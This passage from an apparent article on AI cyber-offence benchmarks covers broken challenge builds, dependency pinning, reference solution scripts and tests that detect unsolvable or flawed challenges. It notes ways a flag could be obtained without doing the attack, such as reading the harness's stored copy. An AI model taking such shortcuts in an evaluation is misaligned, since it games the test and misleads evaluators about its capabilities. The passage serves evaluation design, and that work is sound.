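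0sec dates Debian's move to 2023, before XBOW released the benchmark, so either the date is wrong or more than a third of the challenges were already broken at release.

Two other teams repaired similar numbers of targets, about 40 in *Baselines Before Architecture* and about 42 in *Mako*. Some of Mako's failures came from its developers' Apple hardware, but the paper also lists discontinued Debian and Ubuntu package archives as a cause. 0sec's two smaller tests add less evidence because they seem to have mostly counted the same broken challenges again. They found 12 failures in the first 30 challenges and 21 in the first 50, the same numbers that its full list shows for those challenges.

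The failures make scores hard to compare, but 0sec's figures overstate the effect. pwnkit found 45 flags in one run and 91 on a repaired copy, but the second figure combines the best results of 74 runs with different settings, so some of the increase came from extra attempts.

Repairs can also change the challenge. Most of the Debian failures need only a new download address, but some repaired copies change more than that. For example, XBEN-099 includes a text field with a hint about how to find the first user. pwnkit's developers compared two repaired copies and found that the hint had been removed from one. Anyone reporting a score should name the exact copy used and list any further repairs.

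*ExploitBench* tries to prevent this kind of decay. It identifies its Debian base image by digest and takes other packages from a public archive of dated Debian snapshots. It also fixes the versions of V8's source code, build tools and dependencies. According to its comparison with two rival benchmarks, ExploitGym downloads current packages during the build, and CyberGym leaves dependencies unpinned.

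Pinning still relies on the archives staying online. Storing finished images avoids that, but ExploitBench's 41 images take about 80 gigabytes each uncompressed, or up to 3.3 terabytes in total. ExploitBench doesn't have to rebuild them for every run, because its checker creates the random values when the agent submits an exploit. A flag challenge can also avoid rebuilding its image for every run if the harness plants the flag when the container starts.

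### Solutions that have to find the flag

A target can also build correctly and still be impossible to solve, as XBEN-099 was in pwnkit's harness. UK AISI reports that a change to Kali Linux, which many evaluations run on the agent's machine, once made many evaluations unsolvable. It recommends running a reference solution automatically whenever the evaluation changes, so that developers find such faults before they need the results.

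A solution script has to carry out the attack. Printing a stored flag doesn't test the target, and neither does reading the harness's private copy, which exists whether or not the target has one. For Parcel Desk, the script would repeat the honest solve, from the stray quotation mark to the staff notes, and print any string it finds there in the flag's format. If the harness never planted the flag, the script finds nothing and the test fails before any model runs. If the script went straight to the `notes` table, the test could pass even when the error message that gives the agent its first clue had disappeared. UK AISI similarly advises against using privileged knowledge in solution scripts.

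A solution can leave files behind or crash the target, so the harness should run the solution on a separate copy of the target and delete that copy afterwards. If each container receives its flag at start-up, the harness also has to check that the flag reached the agent's own container.

Wan runs four kinds of test on each challenge. Ordinary use must work without revealing the secret, and a reference attack must succeed without reading the answer from disk. Attempts that skip a required step must fail. After a security fix, the reference attack must fail and ordinary use must still work.

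The test of ordinary use would have caught picoCTF's faulty ZOR instance, in which the message was never encrypted. The instance would have passed a check that only ran the reference solution, because decrypting with a key of zero leaves the readable message unchanged.

A test also has to run on the instance that the agent is about to receive. A fault like ZOR's affects only one instance in 100, so a test on a single random instance would miss it 99% of the time. Wan reran the tests three times on 359 versions of the challenges, all with the same seed, and every one passed, but did not retest another 1,028 versions with other seeds.

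A challenge can pass all four tests and still not measure the skill it's meant to. Wan withdrew seven of 88 challenge designs after inspecting their code, although all seven had passed. One was supposed to test a flaw in HTTP/2, a version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, but its server didn't run HTTP/2.
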